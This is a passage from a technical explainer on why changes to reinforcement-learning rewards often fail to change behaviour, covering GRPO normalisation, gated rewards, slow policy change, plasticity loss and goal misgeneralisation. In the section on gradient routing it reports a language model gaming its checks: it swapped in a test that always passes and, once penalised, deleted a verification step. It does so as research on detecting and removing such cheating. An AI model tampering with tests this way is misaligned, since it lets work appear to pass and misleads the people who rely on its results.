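| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1% |
| No prediction reward | | 49.5% |

Cutting the weight to a tenth changed neither the size of the advantages nor the outcome. The agents had learned to stay where they could predict everything. Wang replayed a smaller model that had collapsed in the same way. It visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. Such an agent fails more often, so there are more groups where every attempt fails, which gives the prediction term even more influence.

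Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation raised the final success rate from about 1% to 51.6%. A model trained the same way without the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the reward no longer did harm but still didn't help. The change prevented the collapse but didn't reverse it. When Wang made it 70 steps after a model's success rate had first dropped to zero, the model failed every game in the next 11 tests. Dropping the groups where every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%. In a single run, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also avoided a collapse.

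This cancellation requires the attempts to earn equal or nearly equal task rewards and the extra term to vary much more than anything else in the group. If the invalid-action penalties vary much more than the extra term, λ also drops out, but the advantages then reflect the penalties. λ matters when the two variations are of similar size, so a small enough λ would eventually reduce the term's influence. Wang acknowledges that the three-value test alone can't show which part was driving the advantages. The better evidence is that models with the same penalties and no prediction reward never collapsed.

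Wang ran most variants with only one seed, and all the models in the main comparisons came from one family, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The collapse recurred in a simulated online shop, where success ended at 1% instead of 60%. The shop gives partial scores, so complete failure was not the cause there. According to Wang, those scores varied so little within a group that the prediction term still dominated.

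The fault is in the learning, because the specification strongly favours winning at all three weights. A designer who saw these agents standing still would naturally blame the prediction reward and lower its weight, perhaps several times, without effect.

### When one term is much easier to earn

Even when a weight works as intended, an easy reward can dominate a hard one. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with two rewards, 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, expecting the model to prioritise length less.

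Before training, 85.6% of the model's answers to problems from AIME, a hard mathematics contest, were over the length limit. After GRPO training with a length weight of 1, only 2.1% were. Lowering the weight to 0.75 and then to 0.5 shifted this share by 0.4 and 0.2 points. These shifts could be chance, because with 30 problems and 16 answers to each, the standard error of a 2% rate is at least 0.7 points. Overlong answers became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25.

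Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being easier to earn, since a model can stop early on any problem but must solve it to answer correctly. When they trained a smaller model, it earned almost the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

The weighted sum also explains part of the result. Suppose a long answer is correct with probability p_L and a short one with probability p_S. If w is the length weight, the long answer earns p_L on average and the short one earns p_S + w, so short answers earn more whenever w is greater than p_L − p_S. On AIME, the model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% while the share of overlong answers fell by 83.5 points. If shortening caused the whole loss, it reduced expected correctness by about 0.06 per shortened answer. For a typical problem, then, short answers were still optimal at a weight of 0.25, and the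 designer's edits from 1 to 0.5 left the weight well above the threshold.

GRPO's normalisation weakens the edit further. In a group where half the answers are correct and, independently, half are short, the formula for a scaled term gives the length reward a standard deviation of 0.71 at a weight of 1, 0.60 at 0.75, 0.45 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.25. Halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 therefore cuts the length reward's influence by only 37%. If all the answers are wrong, the length weight cancels completely, as λ does in Wang's failed groups.

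### Paying the easy reward only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. A short answer now earns p_S × (1 + w) on average, so it beats a long one only if w is more than p_L/p_S − 1. The difference is largest on hard problems, as these made-up examples show.

| Chance that a long answer is correct | Chance that a short answer is correct | Short is better, with length always rewarded, if w is above | Short is better, with length rewarded only when correct, if w is above |
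|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 45% | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.20 | 2.00 |

When the model always receives the length reward, short answers are best on all three problems at every weight from 1 to 0.25. When that reward depends on correctness, short answers are still best on the easy problem at all these weights, but on the middle one only at 0.5 and above, and never on the hard one. With many problems of varying difficulty, lowering the weight should gradually increase the number of long answers.

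When length was rewarded only for correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, both on AIME and on an easier set of problems. Before this change, the share had moved erratically. Even at a weight of 1, the model now wrote longer answers. With GRPO, 29.2% of its AIME answers were overlong, and its accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. The change also removes the worst effect of normalisation, because when every answer in a group is wrong, they all now receive a length reward of zero.

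Verma reached a similar remedy after a worse failure, in which the search agent's accuracy fell while its reward held steady. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. One was F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how far the agent's answer overlaps with the correct one. Another gave the agent points if the passages it retrieved supported its answer, and the other three took points away for the number of searches, for repeated searches and for badly formed ones.

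After 1,000 training steps the agent was doing well on these behaviours, with about 88% of its answers supported by retrieved text, but fewer were correct. At step 1,302 its answers became so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again by step 1,416. Verma argues that new weights would only have moved the problem, since some mixture of good behaviours would always have been an easier way to earn reward than answering correctly.

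Verma's solution was to multiply the behaviour terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + g × B, where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

B is the weighted total of the four behaviour terms, and g rises from 0 for a wrong answer to 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Suppose one answer has an F1 of 0.3 and a B of 0.4, and another has an F1 of 0.5 and a B of 0. The plain sum scores them 0.7 and 0.5, but the gated reward scores them 0.37 and 0.5. The gate also removes the penalties when the answer is wrong, so a wrong answer after a dozen repeated searches scores the same as a wrong answer after one.

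An answer that is correct and well supported scores highest under the plain sum too, so a perfect learner would have had no reason to give up correctness. Although Verma blames the form of the reward, the collapse therefore looks like a learning fault that a reward change can fix, like the pit worth 5. The gate may not be the only thing that prevented the collapse. In a later comparison, Verma removed the gate from an improved agent that also had a safeguard against losing variety in its answers. That agent did worse than the gated one but didn't collapse.

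A smooth gate gives partial credit, so it is less likely than an all-or-nothing gate to give every answer in a group the same score. This is a better reason to prefer it than the one Verma partly relies on, that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. Policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward, and Liu and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule worked.

Either kind of gate fails if the model is almost never correct, because the gate then blocks the behaviour terms on nearly every answer. Verma recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks.

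A reward can also be conditional on length instead of correctness. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images, and gave the reward for good writing only when the description's length was within a set ratio of a reference description's length. They chose this over a penalty that grows with the difference in length because they thought the penalty would push the model towards the reference length before it had explored alternatives.

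### Normalising each term separately

Liu and colleagues' main proposal is to change the normalisation. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward term within the group before adding the terms together:

A_i = w₁(R₁ᵢ − R̄₁)/σ₁ + w₂(R₂ᵢ − R̄₂)/σ₂

It then rescales the result over the whole batch. In the two-answer example, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.707 before this last step, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.414, so earning both rewards now counts for more. The weights multiply the terms after the division, so they no longer cancel within a group. The designer must apply them at that point, because a weight written into the reward term itself, such as a penalty of 3 instead of 1, always cancels.

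Some ties remain. If three answers each earn exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the two normalised terms cancel for each answer. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where their method preserves a signal, but their formula gives all three answers zero.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general result. If the code adds up the rewards before normalising, an answer's advantage depends only on its total, so two answers with the same total get the same advantage even if one is accurate and the other well written. They treat this as a defect, but a designer who writes a weighted sum has chosen to count such answers as equally good. Normalising each term separately trains the model on a different objective, in which a term's effective weight is w/σ, its weight divided by its standard deviation in the group, and so changes from prompt to prompt. If correctness and style are equally weighted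 and have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01 in a group, the plain sum gives correctness fifty times as much influence as style, while separate normalisation gives them equal influence.

Whether this helps in practice is disputed.

| Study | Task | Parameters (billions) | Training | Result of normalising separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | using software tools | 1.5 and 3 | 100 steps, five runs per method | accuracy 2.6 and 1.7 points higher than GRPO |
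| Liu and colleagues | competition mathematics | 1.5, 4 and 7 | 500 steps | AIME accuracy 6.3, 2.3 and 2.9 points higher than GRPO |
| Joarder and colleagues | mathematics without an answer key | 1.5 to 7 | 340 steps | better than adding first, but unstable without a further safeguard |
| Ye and colleagues | describing images | 3 and 7 | three starting models | better than adding first |
| Verma | answering questions by searching | 4 | four versions, one stopped by a memory error | no version beat the gated sum |
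| Wang | household text game | 4 | 150 steps, two seeds | no collapse, but 15 and 9 points below a model without the extra reward |

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without correct answers, using one reward for agreeing with the model's other answers to the same problem and another for confidence. The agreement reward lies between 0 and 1, while the confidence reward is on a different scale. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the updates, and accuracy suffered. Normalising each reward separately fixed the imbalance, but training still degenerated at around step 240 until they added a penalty on the few tokens that were reducing the variety of the answers fastest.

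The tool-use experiment is the strongest evidence in favour, because Liu and colleagues averaged five runs per method, but the gains are modest and the models are small.

There is little evidence for Verma's claim that the four failed versions are a clean negative result. Two have no measured best score, a third ran out of memory at about step 213 having learned nothing, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. All four also used Verma's own method, which shares the name GDPO with Liu and colleagues' method but is not the same. Differences like this can matter, since Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without the final rescaling over the batch.

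Verma's explanation is that the five terms were not independent. A thorough search tends to improve the answer and its support but costs more, so the separately normalised terms pull against each other. Verma also found that the correctness signal became diluted, as the arithmetic predicts. If five normalised terms have equal weights and vary independently, correctness accounts for only a fifth of the variance in the advantage.

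Wang's result is consistent with both explanations. The agent won 0.7% of its games in the final test when the prediction reward was added to the total, and 27.9% when that reward was normalised separately. An agent without the prediction reward won 42.9%. The three agents ranked in the same order on the second seed.

The studies' results may differ because their reward terms serve different purposes. Normalising each term separately gives it influence in proportion to its weight, however little the term varies. This helps when the designer wants the model to learn something fully, such as accuracy in a description or the correct format for a tool call. It is harmful when the term is meant as a minor adjustment, such as Verma's search penalties or Wang's prediction reward, because differences too small to matter become as large as differences in correctness. The studies vary in too many other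 ways to confirm this explanation.

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation, as Wang recommends, also has mixed results. When Liu and colleagues tried it on the smaller tool-use model, the model learned to choose tools about as well as with GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format in the final test, compared with 76% under GRPO. Their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while their format reward was only 0 or 1. The division probably helped the model learn the format by magnifying the format reward in groups where the answers were otherwise equally good, though the same magnification ruined Wang's agents.

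## Too little training, and networks that have lost the ability to learn

A new reward term can reach the learning algorithm at full strength and still leave the behaviour unchanged at the end of a run. The run may have been too short, since a policy that strongly prefers one action changes very slowly at first. Or the network may have lost some of its ability to learn, so that updates that would have changed a new network barely affect this one. The behaviour rate looks flat in both cases, but continuing the run solves the problem in the first and wastes computing time in the second.

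### How long a settled policy takes to change

Take the delivery robot again, with a flower penalty of 3. Let p be the share of deliveries on which it takes the detour, and let Δ be the reward gap, meaning the detour's return minus the return from crossing the bed. A single weight θ controls the choice through the softmax rule, which for two actions is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The average return is the return from crossing plus Δ × p. A small rise in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the average return rises with θ at a slope of Δp(1 − p). Gradient ascent with step size η moves θ at η times this slope, and p moves p(1 − p) times as fast as θ does:

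dp/dt = ηΔp²(1 − p)²

This is fastest when p is one half and almost zero when the robot nearly always takes the same route. Integrating it gives the time needed to get from p to one half:

T = [1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / (ηΔ)

When p is small, 1/p is much larger than the other terms, so a policy with p ten times smaller takes about ten times longer to change. Doubling the gap halves the time. The figures for the garden use an η of about 1, from ten deliveries per update and a step size of 0.1 for each.

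| Detours at the start | Time to reach 50%, in units of 1/(ηΔ) | Updates at a penalty of 2 (Δ = 0.26) | Updates at a penalty of 3 (Δ = 1.16) | Updates at a penalty of 6 (Δ = 3.86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 51 | 11 | 3 |
| 1% | 108 | 414 | 93 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 3,880 | 872 | 262 |

Doubling the penalty from 3 to 6 more than triples the gap, because only the part of the penalty above 1.71 makes the detour better. A penalty of 2 makes the detour optimal, but the robot takes more than four times as long to learn it as at 3. A designer who picks a penalty just above the threshold may therefore see no change and overestimate the threshold.

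These rules about the gap hold for plain gradient ascent. GRPO's rescaling can cancel the effect of a larger gap, and so can Adam, an update rule that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients.

The same formula gives the time a policy took to settle, so the retraining time is the original training time multiplied by the old gap and divided by the new one. Suppose a new robot starts out choosing its route at random and trains for 1,000 updates with no flower penalty. Without the penalty, crossing is better by 1.54. The designer then adds the penalty of 3 and resumes training.

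| Updates since the penalty | Share of deliveries that take the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066% |
| 100 | 0.071% |
| 1,000 | 0.27% |
| 1,300 | 4.1% |
| 1,326 | 50% |
| 1,337 | 90% |

After as many updates as the original run had, the robot still tramples the flowers on 99.7% of its deliveries, but 337 updates later it has almost stopped. Real training is less predictable because each update uses ten sampled deliveries instead of the true average. There is about an even chance that the robot takes no detour in any of the deliveries sampled for the first 100 updates.

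A designer can tell slow progress from none by reading p from the network's output instead of counting detours. While p is small, 1/p falls by about ηΔ per update. Here it falls from 1,525 to 1,409 in the first 100 updates, which suggests that the switch is about 1,200 updates away. For a language model, the designer can track the probability that the model gives to a few written examples of the wanted answer. The forecast assumes that one weight controls the behaviour, so for a large network the direction of the trend is more reliable than the predicted time of the switch.

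Keeping a policy from settling so far during the original training also helps. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.5, that training could not have pushed detours below 4.4%, and the robot would have switched in fewer than 25 updates. But the bonus also keeps the new policy from settling, so the robot would still cross the bed on about 9% of its deliveries.

### Why a rare behaviour grows so slowly

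One factor of p in the growth rate comes from the softmax rule. The other is there because the robot generates its own training data, so a detour it rarely takes rarely contributes to an update. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) separates the two by comparing reinforcement learning with learning from correct answers. When a network imitates the correct choice, p grows at ηp(1 − p)². Reaching one half then takes 3.1, 5.6 and 7.9 units of 1/η from starting points of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so each tenfold drop in the starting p adds no more than 2.5 units. This helps explain why a few scripted examples, like those Li and Shi added to their agents' training, can have such a large effect.

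*Ray Interference* is mainly about networks that learn several things at once. Schaul and colleagues trained a small network to choose the right action in each of two situations, with some weights shared between them. Improving in one situation set back its learning in the other, so the network often mastered one and then hit a long plateau before starting on the other. The plateaus disappeared when the situations had separate weights or when the network learned from correct answers. With eight situations, each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. If a model's accuracy and its flattery share weights, a flattery penalty might seem to have no effect until the model has finished improving its accuracy.

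A policy can also get stuck on a second-best behaviour. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with 94% of its probability on the worst action, 5% on the second-best and 1% on the best. Each action's weight changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so the second-best action's weight initially rises more than four times as fast as the best action's. The policy moves to the second-best action and then takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. Swapping the 5% and the 1% brings the policy close to the best action within 100 updates. Penalising one bad habit may therefore lead the model to adopt a slightly less bad one and keep it.

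Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, tackle this by giving more weight to updates from actions that are both rare and better than average. They prove that in the limiting version, which ignores every action that does worse than average, the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier the wrong action was at the start. The proofs cover policies stored as tables, and Mei and Osband found a counterexample for networks with shared weights. Their method still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient on a small neural network.

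Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, trained policies on MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and swapped the left and right controls halfway through 200,000 steps. Averaged over 50 runs, a standard learner with the settings that had worked best before the swap never recovered, and an entropy bonus didn't seem to help. The usual update multiplies the reward signal for a chosen action by 1 minus that action's probability, and this factor is almost zero for a settled policy. Their alternative leaves out the subtraction, and with it the car relearned the task.

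The alternative works partly because the learner's estimate of its return is out of date, as happens with PPO just after a designer adds a penalty. After the swap, the car's estimate was still about −200 but its actual return was much lower, and the resulting updates evened out its action probabilities. A new bonus for a behaviour that never occurs would not have this effect, because the return would still match the estimate.

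Removing the extra factor of p doesn't help if the old training was long. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) removes it with a one-line change, so θ moves at ηΔ however rare the detour is. But θ then also moves at full speed during the original training, and 1,000 updates without a penalty would still take 1,326 to undo. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in rock-paper-scissors, where the payoffs changed every 3,000 rounds. Two learners that build up their preferences from past payoffs approached the best strategy quickly at the start, but slowed down sharply after the payoffs changed. A third learner, which can return to a strategy it has stopped playing, adjusted quickly.

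### Networks that learn less than they used to

In all of these examples, the weights respond normally to whatever signal they receive, whereas plasticity loss is a fault in the network itself. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves its performance less effectively than it would improve that of a freshly initialised network. By this definition the settled robot has lost plasticity too, because a new robot would learn the detour faster.

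Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, use a test that avoids this ambiguity. They take the network's current outputs, add a random offset to each, and train the network for a fixed number of steps to produce the shifted outputs. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this removes:

P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

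Because the test uses no rewards and doesn't depend on which actions the agent chooses, a network with a settled policy but healthy weights should pass it.

The problem was known first in supervised learning. Maheshwari and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ash and Adams in which a network trained on half of a dataset and then on all of it ended up less accurate than one trained on all of it from the start. In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described the *primacy bias* in reinforcement learning, the tendency of agents to overfit their early experience and then learn poorly from later experience. They found that periodically resetting the network often improved its performance. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* that networks trained on a long sequence of tasks become steadily worse at learning new ones. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle,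 Sokar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit new training data from those that fit it but generalise badly because of what they learned early on.

Researchers have proposed several signs of plasticity loss:

- **Inactive units.** Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient and stops learning.
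- **Growing weights.** In a network with normalisation layers, only the direction of the weights matters, not their size. The same step turns a large set of weights less than a small one. If the weights double in size, the effective learning rate falls to a quarter under plain gradient descent and to a half under Adam.
- **Falling feature rank.** The features that a layer computes become near-copies or mixtures of each other, so the layer distinguishes fewer inputs.

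None of these signs is a reliable test. Maheshwari and colleagues note that, for every proposed sign, researchers have constructed cases in which its link with plasticity disappears or reverses. For example, in *Reward Inflation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ReDo, a method that reinitialises inactive units, cut their share from 77% to 35% on a simulated humanoid. But the average return was lower, at 5,494 compared with 5,826 for the untreated agent.

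### Learning a new goal after a million steps

Lee and colleagues also tested a changed reward directly. They trained soft actor-critic on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, rewarding it for running forwards for the first million steps and backwards after that. Half of the 16 runs used ordinary rewards. In the other half, the rewards grew by 2% every 100,000 steps, which had kept more units active in other experiments.

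The agents with growing rewards recovered faster during the first 200,000 steps after the switch, but later the two groups performed about equally well. Over the whole period after the switch, the agents with growing rewards did better, with a p-value of 0.044, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 23. Lee and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show that active units caused the improvement. Growing rewards also make recent records in the replay buffer count for more than old ones, and a buffer of a million records would have been full of rewards for running forwards. This could have sped up the recovery even without a difference in plasticity.

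The ordinary agents caught up without any treatment, so they could still learn to run the opposite way after a million steps of training in one direction. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) found no steady decline over a longer period. Its soft actor-critic agents trained on HalfCheetah for a million steps under each of three sets of physics, and ended with returns of 8,635, 7,544 and 9,405 respectively, averaged over 20 runs. The three settings may not be equally difficult, so these figures could hide a small loss of learning ability, but not a collapse. Reversing a runner's direction is also an easy change to learn from, because every step gives a clear signal. A subtle change to the reward, such as a small penalty for an awkward gait, would be a harder test.

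The evidence that networks lose the ability to learn is better when they train for a long time on a fixed set of data. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on recorded journeys through a maze for 250,000, 500,000, one million or two million steps, with 20 seeds. After this training the four groups scored about equally well, but the policies trained for longer had fewer active units. When the policies began practising in the maze themselves, those trained longest hardly improved.

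Matching the groups on performance rules out the explanation that some policies had more left to learn. But longer training can make a policy more settled, and settled policies improve more slowly even if their networks are healthy. The link with active units is therefore only a correlation.

### When the action noise has shrunk

Robots often choose actions from a continuous range, such as how hard to turn a joint. The policy typically outputs a preferred action, and the robot adds random noise with a standard deviation σ. Training often reduces σ as the robot improves. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shrinking noise explains much of what researchers have attributed to plasticity loss in PPO.

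When σ is small, the agent rarely tries actions far from its current ones. If the new reward requires turning a joint by 0.6 more, a robot with σ at 0.2 tries a turn at least that large about once in 740 actions, and one with σ at 0.1 about once in a billion. A small σ also makes training unstable. The gradient for a sampled action a is proportional to (a − μ)/σ², where μ is the preferred action. Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the typical gradient scales as 1/σ, and Grieco and colleagues prove that the curvature of the training objective grows as 1/σ². Cutting σ from 1 to 0.1 makes gradients ten times larger and the curvature a hundred times larger, so steps that were once safe can overshoot. A settled softmax policy has the opposite problem, because its gradients are close to zero.

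Grieco and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that had learned to reach target positions. They locked its first joint and continued training with 30 seeds. When σ was reset to 1 at the start, the arm solved the altered task within about 100 training iterations. Without the reset it adapted much less well, although a stronger entropy bonus helped. The reset changed only the noise, not the network's weights, so the network had not lost its ability to learn.

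They then ran one policy from each method on a real arm, with 50 target positions. The policy trained after a noise reset scored 0.045 on a measure of accuracy, and the others scored about −0.01. Locking a joint changes how the robot moves, not what earns reward, so the experiment is indirect evidence about reward edits. The same mechanism should apply to them, because a robot that hardly varies its actions can't discover that different ones now score better.

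Grieco and colleagues also used 100 seeds to repeat an experiment from the 2024 *Nature* paper, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. Standard PPO eventually collapses, but a penalty on large weights prevents the collapse and also keeps σ higher. When they gave standard PPO the same σ over time as the agents with the penalty, it performed as well as those agents. They conclude that σ fully explains why several established remedies work. That is a strong claim to base on one benchmark and one algorithm, and it doesn't apply directly to agents that choose from a fixed set of actions.

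### What a recovery proves

A *full reset* replaces all the network's weights with new random ones, and the agent relearns from its replay buffer. Maheshwari and colleagues tested periodic resets on four simulated control tasks with 10 seeds. Over the whole of training, agents with resets did 9% better than agents without them when both made one update per step, and 38% better when both made four. That fits the primacy bias, because more updates per step mean more overfitting to early data. But each reset causes a temporary drop in performance. AltNet avoids the drop by training two networks and choosing actions only with the one that has already relearned.

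Because of the drop, the result depends on when the designer measures it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, humanoids with periodic resets averaged a return of 3,486 over the last 300,000 steps of training, but 5,351 over the last 10,000, after more time to recover. After a reward edit, the new network will learn the old behaviour again unless the designer recomputes the stored rewards before the reset.

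A *partial reset* replaces only some of the weights, such as those of inactive units. *Distillation* trains a new network to copy the old one's behaviour. Huang and colleagues distilled policies that had learned from recorded data, keeping a random part of the new network at its initial values while it learned to copy. Over 16 tasks and five seeds, the total score after further training rose from 826 to 1,119 with one learning algorithm and from 831 to 1,000 with another. A quarter of the gain with the first algorithm came from a single puzzle task, and the method made results worse on some tasks.

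| Treatment | What it renews | What it keeps | What a recovery shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the action noise | the variety of actions | the network's weights | the weights could still learn |
| Partial reset | some of the units | most of the behaviour | new units helped, though the treatment may also have kept the noise from shrinking |
| Distillation | the weights | the behaviour | the old weights were an obstacle, provided the copy has the same noise |
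| Full reset | the weights and the behaviour | the replay buffer | something in the old agent was an obstacle |

A full reset is the most powerful treatment but the least informative, because it removes rigid weights, settled preferences and often the optimiser's running averages all at once. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that it can also remove runaway estimates of future reward. They trained soft actor-critic on three control tasks with random noise in the observations, using five seeds. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the noise increased. In the most difficult settings, the runaway estimates were the main problem and gradual plasticity loss mattered less. If a reset fixes an agent like that, the designer may wrongly blame plasticity loss.

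Distillation has the opposite limitation. A faithful copy of a robot that takes the detour once in a thousand deliveries takes it just as rarely. If the copy still tramples the flowers after further training, that doesn't prove the original network could still learn, because the copy's policy may be as settled as the original's.

A full reset is impractical for a language model because it would erase the pretraining. The nearest equivalent is to go back to the pretrained model and repeat the reinforcement learning with the new reward. If that works, the earlier reinforcement learning was the obstacle, but the designer still can't tell whether it had settled the policy or damaged the network's ability to learn. To find out, the designer can take the model produced by the earlier reinforcement learning and train it on written examples of the wanted behaviour. A network that can still learn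 well should learn from these quickly, however settled its policy is. If the model learns much more slowly than the pretrained model does from the same examples, it has probably lost plasticity.

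## What the network has learned to represent

A network that can still learn quickly may fail to respond to a reward edit because of what it has already learned. It may treat flowers and grass the same, rely on a feature that only happened to accompany the reward, or carry a habit into settings where the reward never applied.

### When one response has to serve two situations

Suppose the delivery robot works in many gardens with the same layout. The straight path crosses flowers in some gardens and grass in the rest, but the network responds to both in the same way, so the policy takes the same route in every garden. If a fraction q of the gardens have flowers and the penalty is P, the straight path returns 8.1 − 0.9Pq on average, while the detour still returns 6.6. The straight path is better until P exceeds 1.71/q.

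| Share of gardens with flowers | Penalty at which the detour becomes the better single route |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.71 |
| 50% | 3.42 |
| 10% | 17.1 |

With flowers in half the gardens, a penalty of 3 no longer makes the detour the better route, so the designer sees no change in behaviour. A penalty of 4 makes the detour better, but the robot then goes round the grass as well and loses 1.5 of return each time.

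A robot that could tell flowers from grass would go around the flowers and across the grass at any penalty above 1.71. If the robot's camera shows the difference, the network can still learn to use it, and the fault is in the learning. If the picture is too coarse to show a flower, neither changing the reward nor training for longer will help, and the designer has to change the input.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran into this problem while training a 135-million-parameter language model to sort lists of 4 to 11 numbers. The reward was the share of positions that matched the sorted list. They also planted a loophole by giving extra reward, on half of the prompts, for copying out the list unsorted.

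In the main version, the prompts without the loophole also asked for a particular output format, which made them easy to recognise. In a harder version, the only clue was that the list began with its largest number. The model didn't use this clue. It tried to copy the list on both kinds of prompt and never learned to sort.

Under Ward and colleagues' reward formulas, a perfect copy scores 1 on prompts where copying is rewarded, the same as a perfect sort, but only about 0.1 on other prompts. Always sorting is therefore the best policy even for a model that can't tell the prompts apart, if we ignore a small penalty for drifting from the starting model. But always copying averages about 0.55, so a model that is still learning to sort, and puts fewer than about 55% of the numbers in the right place, scores higher by copying. The model settled on copying before it could sort, so this is a learning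 fault.

Ward and colleagues compared two remedies. Both relied on a program that flagged exact copies of the lists but missed copies with commas between the numbers. The first remedy deducted reward from flagged answers. The second, their own method GRAFT, does not change the rewards. It adds two groups of new neurons to the network, lets flagged answers update only one of the groups, and deletes that group after training.

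The penalty led to slightly better sorting on the harder version because it made sorting worthwhile on more prompts. GRAFT didn't change what the model tried during training, so the model had no sorted answers to learn from. Ward and colleagues note that removing all the reward for copying would solve the problem, but this requires a monitor that catches every copy.

On most of their tasks, by contrast, the models learned exactly which behaviour the monitor missed. A model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and returned its solution with the code that tested it. With no penalty, it mostly replaced the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised this, it stopped, but in about 26% of its answers it instead deleted the check that it had used each number exactly once. They got similar results at every penalty size they tried. Someone who measured only how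 often the model replaced the test would conclude that the penalty had worked.

GRAFT reduced all kinds of cheating on that task to nearly zero, and the model's puzzle-solving improved by about 16 points. In other settings, though, GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail.

### A coin that is always in the same place

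A network may also respond to a feature that merely accompanies the rewarded one. If the agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call the failure *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

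Success rates can hide that an agent ignores the coin, because it often bumps into the coin anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent being better at dodging monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, and the agent's score hardly changed.

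Suppose the designer notices the problem, raises the coin's reward from 10 to 100 and retrains on the same levels. An agent that runs to the end collects the coin every time, so it gets the same reward as an agent that looks for the coin, whether the coin is worth 10 or 100. A penalty for finishing without the coin would never apply. The reward function is correct, since it rewards collecting the coin wherever the coin is, but on these levels it rewards both goals equally.

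Changing the levels does work. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But small amounts of variety aren't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

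Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that training may still produce a policy that pursues a substitute goal if that goal rarely conflicts with the true one. Suppose every level's return lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. With conflict in 1% of levels, pursuing the substitute lowers average return by at most 0.01. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change this loss as a proportion of the maximum possible return.

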